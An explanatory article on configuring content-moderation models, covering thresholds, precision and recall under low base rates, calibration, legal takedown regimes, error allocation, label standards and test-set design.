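# Setting content-moderation models for user protection or for regulatory compliance

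## How a moderation model decides, and the two purposes it can serve

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the law and the platform's own rules, and acting on whatever breaks them. The platform may delete a post, put a warning over it, show it to fewer people, suspend the account or tell the police. The largest platforms carry too much content for people to read it all. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months of 2025, and the company removed less than 1% of them. Platforms therefore rely on machine-learning models, programs that learn from past examples to estimate whether a new post breaks a rule.

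The model only produces an estimate, so someone still has to decide what counts as a violation, how high the score must be to trigger action, and which figures will show whether the system works. Those decisions depend on what the moderation is for. One purpose is user protection, which means finding harmful posts, including ones that are hard to spot, so that fewer people see them, while leaving harmless posts alone. Another is regulatory compliance, which here means acting on large numbers of obvious violations so that a regulator can see enforcement happening. Most platforms want both and often use the same model for both.

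### From a score to an action

Suppose a painter posts a picture of a nude on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions as a data stream. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process. Bluesky sends the image to Hive, a commercial service whose models return a score between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual concepts, such as sexual activity, self-harm or heavy bleeding. Automod, a set of fixed rules, then compares some of those scores with thresholds, the minimum scores at which it acts. For example, it applies the self-harm label to an image only if its self-harm score is 0.96 or more. If the painting's sexual-content scores reach their own thresholds, Bluesky may label it pornography, which the app hides by default. In 2025, Bluesky applied half of all pornography labels within 5.5 seconds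 of posting.

The painter can appeal. Bluesky has a separate label for sexual themes in art, which by default leaves the picture visible, and the company has said that it mostly applied this label after users appealed against an automatic mistake. The median delay between posting and that label was 10.8 days in 2025. (Bluesky published the Automod rules in 2024 and may have changed them since, but when the researchers ran 336 labelled images through the published version, it flagged 311.)

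Larger platforms usually have options between automatic removal and no action. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes software that may remove a post it rates as nearly certain to break a rule, and that otherwise ranks the post for human reviewers. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), writing as the company's vice-president of integrity, added that the software may reduce the distribution of posts that fall short of the bar for removal. The company, now called Meta, orders the human review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

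Prediction and action are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. Platforms gave a similar account in interviews for *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023), a report for the British regulator Ofcom. A company can therefore change what happens to millions of posts by moving a threshold, without changing the model.

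Some newer systems have no threshold to adjust. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) gave the large language model GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and asked it to label each post 1 or 0. Making such a system stricter or more lenient requires rewriting its instructions.

### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

A system that either removes a post or leaves it up can make two kinds of correct decision and two kinds of error. The figures below are invented but realistic. A platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 are violating, meaning they break the rule the platform is enforcing. Its model catches 95% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and the platform removes everything the model flags.

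| | Post is violating | Post breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| System removes it | True positive: 950 | False positive, or wrongful removal: 9,990 |
| System leaves it up | False negative, or miss: 50 | True negative: 989,010 |

Four measures follow from these cells:

- Precision is the share of removed posts that were violating: 950 / (950 + 9,990), or about 8.7%.
- Recall is the share of violating posts that the system removed: 950 / (950 + 50), or 95%.
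- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (950 + 989,010) / 1,000,000, or 99.0%.
- Prevalence is the share of all content that is violating: 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million posts break its rules. A model with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would remove 950 of them, along with 9,990 harmless posts. More than nine in ten removals would be wrong because violations have such a low base rate. On a test set where half the posts were violating, the same model would have 99% precision, meaning 99% of its removals would be correct. To reach 90% precision on the live platform without losing any recall, it could flag no more than about one harmless post in 9,500.

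Accuracy does not show any of this. A system that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate on the same million posts, which is higher than the model's score, but it would protect nobody. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a filter from ten keywords and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which human annotators had marked as toxic. The filter found a third of the toxic comments, and 58% of what it removed was toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but removing nothing would have scored 94.1%. Wei, Zufall and Jia therefore argue that the "accuracy" companies must report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, should mean precision and recall.

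The choice of denominator can exaggerate a system's accuracy just as much. For the same quarter of 2025, Meta said that about one in ten removals was a mistake and that it had wrongly removed less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced. Both figures describe the same errors, but only the first helps in judging how far to trust a removal. The second would be low for almost any system that removes little.

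Prevalence can be measured as a share of posts or a share of views. Tonneau and colleagues counted posts and found that, on average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful in a sample from one day on Twitter in September 2022. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company counts views instead, because a violating post may reach a million people or none. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026 and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%, so the 0.1% in the example is of the right order of magnitude. Companies estimate these shares by sampling and labelling content, because user reports are incomplete. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) notes that many harms are under-reported and that some users do not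 report content they went looking for.

### What a threshold does

Each threshold produces one combination of precision and recall, called the system's operating point. Raising the threshold normally means fewer wrongful removals and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Singh and colleagues found examples of such misses when they searched Bluesky for unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones. Among 336 such images, they judged 36 to be violations that both Bluesky and the published rules had missed. In 22 of the 36, Hive had given a relevant concept a score of at least 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were on concepts that the rules ignore, so changing the threshold would not have caught them.

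For some kinds of content, no threshold works well. Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used hate-speech models on their sample of tweets and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how serious false positives are compared with false negatives.

### Two senses of calibration

People who work on moderation use "calibrating" in two senses. One is score calibration, which means matching scores to real frequencies, so that about 80 of 100 posts scored 0.8 are violating. If scores are well calibrated, at least 96% of the posts above a threshold of 0.96 should be violating. Without score calibration, the threshold doesn't show what share of those posts are violating.

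This kind of calibration can fail when the base rate of violating posts on a platform differs from the rate in the training data. Developers often train on balanced data, as Wei and colleagues did for one of their classifiers by discarding harmless examples until the two classes were equal in size. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct on such data, meaning the odds are 4 to 1 that the post is violating. On a platform where one post in 1,000 is violating, and posts otherwise look as they did in training, the odds fall by a factor of 999, to about 1 to 250. The model still gives the post a score of 0.8, but the chance that it is violating is about 0.4%.

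The other sense is about whether the whole system's definition of a violation, thresholds and measures of success fit the platform's goals. Well-calibrated scores do not guarantee this fit. A model that gave every post in the example a score of 0.001 would have perfectly calibrated scores but detect nothing. Calibrated scores are also not always necessary, because only the order matters if people review posts from the highest score down. The hate-speech models that failed at making decisions automatically in Tonneau and colleagues' test still ranked tweets fairly well, with about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% by score.

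### Blatant and borderline cases

Some violations are so blatant that almost any trained reviewer would recognize them at a glance. Others are borderline because their status depends on context, intent, coded language or a close reading of the rule. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says that the company's software handles repeated violations and obviously graphic or extreme content well, while reviewers tend to do better where it is unclear how a policy applies.

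In the Bluesky audit, annotators agreed that all 111 sampled posts with the pornography label were unsafe, but only about half of the 112 labelled "rude". Some of that disagreement may come from missing context rather than mislabelling by Bluesky. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and the annotators read them without the surrounding conversation, which a moderator may have had. But this dependence on context is what makes such posts borderline. Three native speakers judged each tweet in Tonneau and colleagues' sample as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

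A blatant violation may harm nobody, such as a nude photograph on a platform that forbids nudity, while a borderline one, such as a veiled threat, can be dangerous. Bluesky's moderators apply the "threat" label by hand, and in 2025 the median post had been up for 10.8 days when it received the label. Alarming vocabulary doesn't make a case blatant either. Tonneau and colleagues searched a full day of Twitter for nine phrases that call outright for killing members of a protected group, chosen because they seemed unambiguous. Of the 90 matches, five were real violent hate.

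### Where the two purposes part

High precision doesn't guarantee that a moderation system protects users, although "precise" suggests careful and protective in everyday speech. If a system acted only on blatant cases among the same million posts, it might remove 200 posts, 198 of them violating. Its precision would be 99% and its accuracy 99.92%, better than either the eager model or the idle one, but it would leave up 802 of the 1,000 violating posts.

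Bluesky's service came close to this pattern in the audit. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues judged 27 to be unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of those and none of the others, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 41%, but even at 41% most unsafe posts would go unlabelled. Automated labels caught all six posts, while manual labels caught none.

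Statistics about enforcement can mislead in the same way. In 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found more than 97% before any user complained. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* describes internal documents, made public by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, in which Facebook's own researchers estimated that it was acting on only 3 to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. Rosen conceded that the 97% left out whatever the company missed, and asked critics to look at prevalence, the share of views that were of hate speech, then about 0.05%. A count of items removed, restricted or reported is even weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues note that takedowns of hate speech can rise because there is more of it, because the platform is moderating more of it, or because the platform's policy has changed.

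A platform can set a high threshold in good faith. Rosen defended Facebook's as protecting users, arguing that a lower one would have removed posts by people describing or condemning the hatred they had experienced. A threshold with high precision and low recall can serve users well if people review posts that score just below it or the platform shows those posts to fewer readers, but it serves them badly if the platform does nothing about posts below it.

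The two purposes also overlap a good deal. Laws on illegal content exist to protect people, and removing an obvious scam within seconds satisfies the regulator and spares the victim. The purposes differ mainly over borderline cases, which are slow to review and add little to a count of removals. A moderator who reads a whole thread to work out whether a reply is a threat produces one removal at most, while software can remove thousands of copies of an already matched image in the same time. If a platform reports removals, the moderator's work barely changes the total, but a platform that tracks how often its users encounter threats has a reason to pay for that work.

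## Stating the purpose and deciding which errors matter most

A platform that wants its users to see fewer threats should write down that aim, and the mistakes it is willing to accept, before anyone builds or buys a model. The aim alone doesn't settle which mistakes matter most, because one model's score can trigger several different actions, and a mistake that hardly matters for one action can be serious for another.

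### One score, four actions

Suppose a platform's model scores posts for threats of violence, its scores are well calibrated, and 100 posts score 0.9. About 90 of them are threats. The rest may be song lyrics, jokes between friends or quotes of abuse the poster received. The platform could remove all 100 posts, leave them up but show them to fewer people, block them only in countries where they are illegal, or report the people who posted them to the police.

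If a model wrongly flags ten posts out of 100, the harm depends on what the platform does with the flagged posts. If it removes them, ten people lose posts they were entitled to publish. If it reduces their reach, ten people lose some readers and may never notice. If it reports all 100 authors to the police, ten people may face questions about a joke or a lyric.

Blocking a post in one country often begins with a request rather than a model's score. According to Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law*, governments, courts, private organizations and members of the public can report that a post violates local law, and the company reviews these reports. Software can then look for other posts the request should cover.

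| Action | Who a wrongful action hurts | Who a miss hurts | Can the platform undo the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The author, and readers who needed the post, such as people warned by a victim who quoted a threat | The target of the threat, and bystanders who stop posting because of it | It can restore a post, but often after interest has passed. It cannot make people unsee a threat. |
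| Reduced reach | The author, who loses readers and may not know why | The target, and everyone whose feed keeps showing the post | It can restore the ranking but not the lost views. An author who never finds out cannot appeal. |
| Blocking in one country | The author, and readers in that country | The people whom the local law protects | It can lift the block, though it may need a court or ministry to agree first. |
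| Report to police | The author, who may face questioning or arrest, and officers who lose time | The target, who may come to physical harm | Hardly ever. The police keep what they have learned, and a warning that comes too late is useless. |

A platform can reduce a post's reach on weaker evidence than it needs to remove the post, because a mistaken reduction does less harm. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek applies the same reasoning to the protections a platform owes its users. She writes that it may be acceptable to give people little say when the platform attaches an information link to every post that mentions 5G, but that closing someone's account calls for robust safeguards.

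Deciding whether to make a police report is harder, because a wrongful report and a missed one can both do lasting damage, and moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. A platform can reduce both only by adding information, which usually means having a person promptly read the whole conversation.

### Which errors the law punishes

A platform cannot weigh these harms entirely as it likes, because laws attach duties and penalties to some errors and not others. A team that bases its purpose directly on the penalties will neglect the errors that carry none.

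The DSA is unusual in letting platforms choose the purpose of their automated moderation and requiring them to publish it. According to the European Commission, providers have had to report on their moderation at least once a year since February 2024. Article 15(1)(e), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the report to specify the "precise purposes" of any automated moderation, give indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of the automated means "used in fulfilling those purposes", and describe any safeguards. Most small companies are exempt.

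The link between the error rate and the purpose matters because, if the threat model feeds all four actions, a single error rate would lump together ten posts that lost some readers and ten people whom the police questioned. The clause most naturally reads as requiring a separate purpose and separate figures for each action. A platform that gives its purpose as "detecting content that violates our policies" has not said whether it would rather miss threats or remove jokes. The article sets no maximum error rate, so it doesn't directly penalize either kind of error, but it can expose a platform that has never decided between them.

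Germany took a different route with its Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, most of which it repealed in 2024 as the DSA took over. According to an analysis that Douek cites, platforms had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal content within seven days. The longer deadline allowed more time for borderline cases. Still, the law penalized platforms for leaving reported illegal posts up but not for taking lawful posts down, and it gave them no reason to look for illegal posts that nobody had reported.

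Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* sets a standard of evidence in section 192: a service must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is. Ofcom explained in its consultation on the rules that a service makes this judgement from the information reasonably available to it. The Act also takes into account the service's size and whether people or software make the judgement. Ofcom published its final Illegal Content Judgements Guidance on 16 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ofcom Online Safety Guidance on Judgement for Illegal Content*, and consulted on an update in March and April 2026.

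Reasonable grounds require much less evidence than a criminal conviction. A service can therefore remove a post that no jury would find illegal and still have applied the test correctly. It breaches the duty if it leaves a post up when reasonable grounds exist. Ofcom adds that services may remove more than the law requires, as long as their terms make this clear and they still remove illegal content in time. The Act also addresses wrongful removal by requiring services to have regard to freedom of expression and to take complaints from users whose posts they remove, but these duties are separate from the test that decides whether a post comes down.

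The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images published without the consent of the person they show, including fakes made with AI. The president signed it on 19 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026, as Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes* reports. Under the statute's text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 47*, a platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A platform that removes an image in good faith, because the circumstances made it look unlawful, is not liable even if the image proves to be lawful.

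So the Act punishes a platform for failing to act on a request and shields it when it removes too much. There are good reasons for that choice with this harm, because a victim cannot recover from a miss once strangers have saved the picture, while the person who posted a lawful intimate image usually loses little if it is removed. But a platform takes a legal risk if it stops to check a doubtful request and almost none if it removes the picture immediately, which helps anyone who wants a lawful but embarrassing picture taken down. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that the harm is serious but still calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

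India has gone furthest on speed. The legal publisher Chambers sets the old deadlines beside those of 2026:

- For a government order, the platform now has 3 hours instead of 36.
- For a complaint about nudity, impersonation or sexual deepfakes, it has 2 hours instead of 24.
- For complaints about other unlawful or harmful content, it has 36 hours instead of 72.
- For user complaints in general, it has 7 days instead of 15.

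*India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) describes a second change, under which large platforms must now use automated tools to block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under government notices. A platform that fails to do so risks losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post. By the government's figures, agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or nearly 2,000 a day.

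Vengattil and Kalra (2026) report in *What is Modi's automated takedown law* that a single takedown order now starts an automated search for copies. According to Sinha, Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automatic detection of exact copies rather than to more orders. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party disputes that account. It has petitioned the Delhi High Court over blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes, arguing that all they have in common is the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site, has asked the same court to restore two Instagram reels reporting on Supreme Court proceedings. Meta opposed the Congress petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January.

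Even if Meta is right about every copy, when an official wrongly orders one post down, the software also wrongly blocks every identical post it finds. The people who posted them may not hear about it. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports that the rules do not require anyone to inform users of takedown orders, although a High Court has held that telling them is essential to natural justice. India's rules thus punish delay and missed copies but have no comparable penalty for blocking lawful speech. They also do little about people who alter what they repost. Douek notes that after the 2019 Christchurch massacre, users uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions of the video to Facebook, altered to evade detection.

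A platform could meet every German, American and Indian deadline described here without looking for harmful posts that nobody had complained about, apart from exact copies of reported ones. Complying with these laws is therefore a poor substitute for deciding what its moderation is for.

### Douek's case for choosing errors openly

Douek argues that short removal deadlines are themselves a choice between errors, one that forces platforms to over-remove. She says legislators seldom admit this because they assume a platform could remove the bad posts and leave the good ones if it tried harder. Her article argues at length against that assumption.

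Douek starts from an episode early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop profiteering. Within weeks its software was blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospitals, while scammers' mask advertisements were still getting through. Both were failures, but any rule that a platform applies at scale will produce some of each. Douek thinks the useful question is whether Facebook should have caught most of the advertisements quickly, even if that meant blocking some volunteers, or spared the volunteers and let more advertisements run.

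Scale makes errors unavoidable. Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day. If 99% of those actions had been right, the company would still have made about 11,000 mistakes a day, not counting the posts it wrongly left alone. A platform also cannot settle each case as it arises, because its staff make the important decisions in advance, when they train and deploy the model. Unlike a court, which judges one speaker at a time, whoever sets a threshold decides about all future speakers at once, knowing that some of those decisions will be wrong.

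The pandemic made this choice visible for a few months. When platforms sent their human reviewers home, they relied more on automation rather than using less of it and leaving more harmful posts up. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all warned that mistakes would increase. Douek thinks the emergency made this choice unusually easy, and that every moderation policy involves milder versions of it.

Her best example concerns images of child sexual abuse, where almost everyone agrees about the harm. In 2019 Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, offered its customers a tool that compares uploads with a database of known images. Requiring a very close match would let altered images through, but accepting looser matches would flag innocent pictures, which Cloudflare feared would waste limited resources and overwhelm an already strained reporting system. Cloudflare let each customer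 choose its own threshold because it believed a single global standard would miss more abuse. So even with agreement about the harm, the choice of threshold depended on what a site was for and who would handle the alerts.

### The objection from individual rights

Someone whose post a platform has wrongly removed may not care that the overall error rate is reasonable. Douek herself raises this objection, asking, "Who is anyone to plan to get decisions about free speech wrong?" Free expression is a right that belongs to individuals, and on one influential view, which she traces to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, weighing a right against other interests amounts to denying it. Telling a user that her post fell within a tolerated 5% error rate explains the system's design but doesn't justify removing the post, which broke none of the platform's rules.

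An average error rate can also hide which groups the errors affect. A platform could keep wrongful removals below 1% overall while most of them affected speakers of one dialect, members of one religion or supporters of one party. If the Indian petition is right, something like this has happened to people who post about Rahul Gandhi.

Douek offers four replies. First, platforms already balance speech against other interests, so refusing to discuss the balancing only hides it. A platform that removed only what American constitutional law allows governments to suppress would soon fill with spam and pornography. Second, balancing doesn't dictate the result, since a platform can give speech as much weight as it likes. Third, a duty to use the least restrictive effective measure will often lead a platform to label a post or reduce its reach instead of removing it. Fourth, systems built on strict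 categories and systems built on balancing tend to converge in practice.

Some of these meet the objection better than others. The freedom to give speech heavy weight also allows giving it little, and convergence between legal traditions does little for someone whose post has been removed. The preference for milder measures is a better answer because it makes each error less severe. Her strongest point, made elsewhere in the article, is that no legal system guarantees a correct decision. Courts also allocate errors, for example through burdens of proof. American free-speech doctrine errs almost entirely towards allowing speech, which is as much a choice about errors as erring towards removal would be.

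Douek also sees how companies could abuse her argument. In 2020 Facebook failed to remove a militia's page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and Mark Zuckerberg called it an operational mistake. It later emerged that users had reported the militia's event 455 times, two-thirds of all the reports about events that day. The fact that errors are inevitable does not excuse one like this. Douek wants platforms to publish their error rates and give reasons for them, and she accepts that sometimes no achievable rate will be good enough. Live video of violence may be such a case, and if so, platforms should restrict the feature.

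That still leaves the author with no reason for the removal of her own post. Klonick (2023) addresses this gap in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to a later article in which Douek called the focus on individual posts misguided. Klonick agrees that moderation is a system but argues that individual decisions are "essential components" of it, and that treating the systemic and individual approaches as rivals endangers the protections for users that scholars and advocates fought hard to win.

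The two can work together if they apply at different stages. Before the model runs, the platform justifies the error rate, including how the errors fall on different groups. After the model acts, the platform owes each affected author a reason and a way to get a mistake corrected. The DSA covers both stages. Article 15 covers error rates, and Article 17 requires a statement of reasons for each decision to restrict content, as *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes. Platforms send these statements to a public database. This works only for errors that a platform can correct. When it cannot correct them, as with a police report, the rights objection succeeds, and the model should not act alone.

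### A model purpose statement

A team whose only aim was to meet a German-style deadline could state its purpose in a line: remove within 24 hours any reported post that a reviewer would call illegal at a glance. That would be clear and honest, and it would leave out the veiled threat in a long thread. A statement written for user protection has to be longer, because it must name the harm, say which error is worse for each action and set an error budget, the share of wrong decisions that the platform declares in advance it will tolerate. For threats of violence it might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

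> We run this model so that people can use our service without receiving threats of violence and anyone in real danger gets help in time. A threat is a statement that someone will or should physically harm an identifiable person. Quoting, reporting or condemning a threat does not count as one. We consider missing a threat worse than briefly limiting a harmless post's reach, so we reduce the reach of doubtful posts while a reviewer looks at them, and we accept that up to 30% will turn out to be harmless. We remove a post without human review only if we expect at most 5% of such removals to be wrong. We tell the author why, and we aim to decide appeals within a day. We report a user to the police only after a trained reviewer has read the whole conversation, because we cannot take a report back. If a country's law obliges us to block a post that our own rules allow, we block it in that country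 only, tell the author which law applies unless we are legally barred from doing so, and count the block separately. We judge our work by how often users see threats, how long serious threats stay up and how many harmless posts we remove, in each language we serve. We do not treat the number of removals as a sign of success. If wrongful removals in any language exceed our limit, we send all cases in that language to human reviewers until we have fixed the cause.

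## Setting the label standard

The purpose statement for threats defines a threat in one sentence. Before a team can train or test a model, people have to decide which of several thousand example posts fit that definition. The rule they follow is the label standard. A mistake in the standard is hard to notice because the team usually tests the model against labels that follow the same standard. If it leaves out veiled threats, a model that misses them can still score well.

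### Three questions about the same post

A labeller can judge whether a post is illegal, whether it breaks the platform's policy, or whether it harmed or distressed someone. An instruction such as "mark harmful posts" leaves each labeller to choose which of these to judge.

Two invented posts show how the answers can differ. In one, a stranger replies to a town councillor, "Great speech! Check your brakes before you drive home lol." In the other, a mother writes that a man on the bus shouted a racial slur at her son and nobody said anything, and she spells the slur out.

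| Question | The joke about brakes | The quoted slur |
|---|---|---|
| Is it illegal? | Perhaps. It depends on the country, and on whether the same person has threatened her before. | Almost certainly not |
| Does it break the policy? | Not on a literal reading of the purpose statement, which covers statements that someone "will or should" come to harm | No, if the policy exempts people who quote abuse to condemn it. Yes, if it bans the word outright. |
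| Did it distress someone? | Probably the councillor, unless the stranger turns out to be an old friend | Possibly some readers, who have been called the same word |

The legal answer often depends on facts outside the post, and the answer about distress depends on who reads it. Trained strangers can answer the policy question from the post and the policy document, so it is the natural one for training a model. The other two questions help to check the policy. Here they show a gap, because the definition allows the reply about brakes, which may be illegal and probably frightened the councillor. A team that cares about user protection would reword the definition to cover hints, but a team that only had to remove obviously illegal posts could leave it unchanged.

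Labelling by distress might instead teach the model to take down the mother's post because the word upsets some of her readers.

### One written rule or many opinions

A team can ask labellers to apply one written rule whatever they think of it, or to record their own views. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive, and compares them in a small experiment. The researchers split 60 people at random into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group also judged whether it was hate speech, but with only a short definition.

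The agreement score, where 1 is again perfect, was 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for the group giving their own views, and 0.15 for the group with the short definition. People who had only a definition seem to have relied on their own opinions. The one-sentence definition in the purpose statement would probably do no better, so the team has to write guidelines that work through cases like the two above.

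Enforcement needs the prescriptive approach, whether the aim is user protection or regulatory compliance, because a platform should treat similar posts alike and users need a rule they can read and dispute. When labellers disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the team can fix both. Strong agreement doesn't show that the rule is good, though, because labellers can apply a rule consistently even if it misses veiled threats.

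Descriptive labels can show which users a rule fails. Röttger and colleagues cite research finding that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate comments as toxic, and that non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A platform that wants to protect users needs to know about both patterns. Such labels are expensive because each post needs ratings from many people. One project that Röttger and colleagues describe recruited 641 annotators to label 15 posts.

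### Asking about facts or about rule-breaking

The wording of the question matters even with a written rule. It seems efficient to ask labellers only factual questions, such as whether a post names a person or mentions violence, and let software work out whether the post breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested in *Judging facts, judging norms* whether this gives the same labels as asking people directly if the rule was broken.

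The researchers invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's dog rules and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they used 2,000 images or snippets of text, and 20 people labelled every item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if any feature was. In the judgement condition, people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified their answer.

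The two methods should logically agree, but the factual questions produced more violation judgments under all four rules. The average share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was less than 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals that divided the labellers, the share was 63%. Telling people who answered the factual questions what the assessment was for, for example whether a comment was "respectful", did not remove the difference.

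The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of rule-breaking. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items in every setting. On average, they lost as much accuracy as models do when 20 to 40% of their training labels are corrupted. On the comments, better labels improved a small model by 5.5%, while moving to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, however.

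Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation, perhaps because a wrong answer could harm someone. The difference was smallest for forum comments, the closest of the four settings to content moderation, so the effect on a platform may be modest overall and fall mostly on borderline posts. For removals, it still makes sense to show labellers the rule and ask whether the post breaks it. But the labels then include their leniency, so a platform that also sets a high threshold to avoid wrongful removals has allowed for the same risk twice. For a mild action, such as reducing a post's reach while a reviewer looks at it, the stricter factual labels may be better.

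### Past decisions as labels

Some teams save money by using moderators' past decisions as labels. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million such decisions from the public moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. A model trained on those removals would learn to treat ordinary remarks as violations.

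Different moderators took contradictory actions on about one case in seven. In most of these disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. One bot deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". The researchers treated the last action as the correct one, which is reasonable, but it means that the label of a disputed comment depends on who acted on it last. When one human moderator overruled another, the one who prevailed had on average only 51 days more experience.

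### Test sets full of easy cases

Suppose a model catches 98% of blatant violations and 40% of borderline ones. On a test set with 900 blatant and 100 borderline violations, its recall is 92%. On the live platform, other software may already remove most blatant posts. If half of the remaining violations are borderline, its recall falls to 69%.

Blatant cases build up in test sets because teams find examples by searching for slurs or by sampling posts that the existing system has already flagged, and because they often discard posts on which labellers disagree. Röttger and colleagues note that datasets of clearly hateful and clearly harmless posts can produce very high agreement even with minimal guidelines. High agreement may mean only that the examples were easy.

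In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), baseline models were 90 to 93% accurate on explicit hate from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, but only 66 to 76% accurate on a collection that contains implicit hate. The collections also differ in other ways, so implicitness may not explain the whole gap. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), models recognized overt hate in real Bangla posts but misclassified many implicit cases, especially those with sarcasm, humour or emojis. Some also mistook harmless political sarcasm for hate.

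*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared an easy and a realistic test of moderation on Bluesky. The researchers labelled 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated (the easy test) and 1,000 random posts (the realistic one), and gave several leading models Bluesky's written policy. They scored the models by F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. With the full policy, four of the best models scored 0.92 on the moderated posts and between 0.41 and 0.60 on the random ones.

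Much of that drop comes from the base rate, since about 84% of the moderated posts were violating, compared with 2.7% of the random ones. Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, but it also fell, from at least 0.96 to between 0.58 and 0.67. The random sample had so few violating posts that its recall figures are rough, but the fall is what one would expect if Bluesky had caught mainly the easier cases.

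Disputed posts are harder still. Alipour and colleagues gave models each Reddit community's rules and had them approve or remove comments. The best model scored 0.61 on comments that human moderators had handled without dispute and 0.51 on comments they had disagreed about. Guessing would score about 0.5.

A test set of blatant cases suits a platform whose only aim is to remove obviously illegal posts quickly, because it measures that task. For user protection, the team should score blatant and borderline cases separately and add a random sample from the live platform. The borderline score will look poor, partly because people disagree about the right answers.

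### Models that take the written policy as input

Changing a label standard used to mean relabelling thousands of examples and retraining the model. Some newer models instead receive the written policy along with each post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two such models, released in October 2025, and explains that developers can revise the policy without retraining and inspect the model's reasoning. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar model for conversations with AI systems, including images. The model takes a list of rules and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and the name of the rule that applies.

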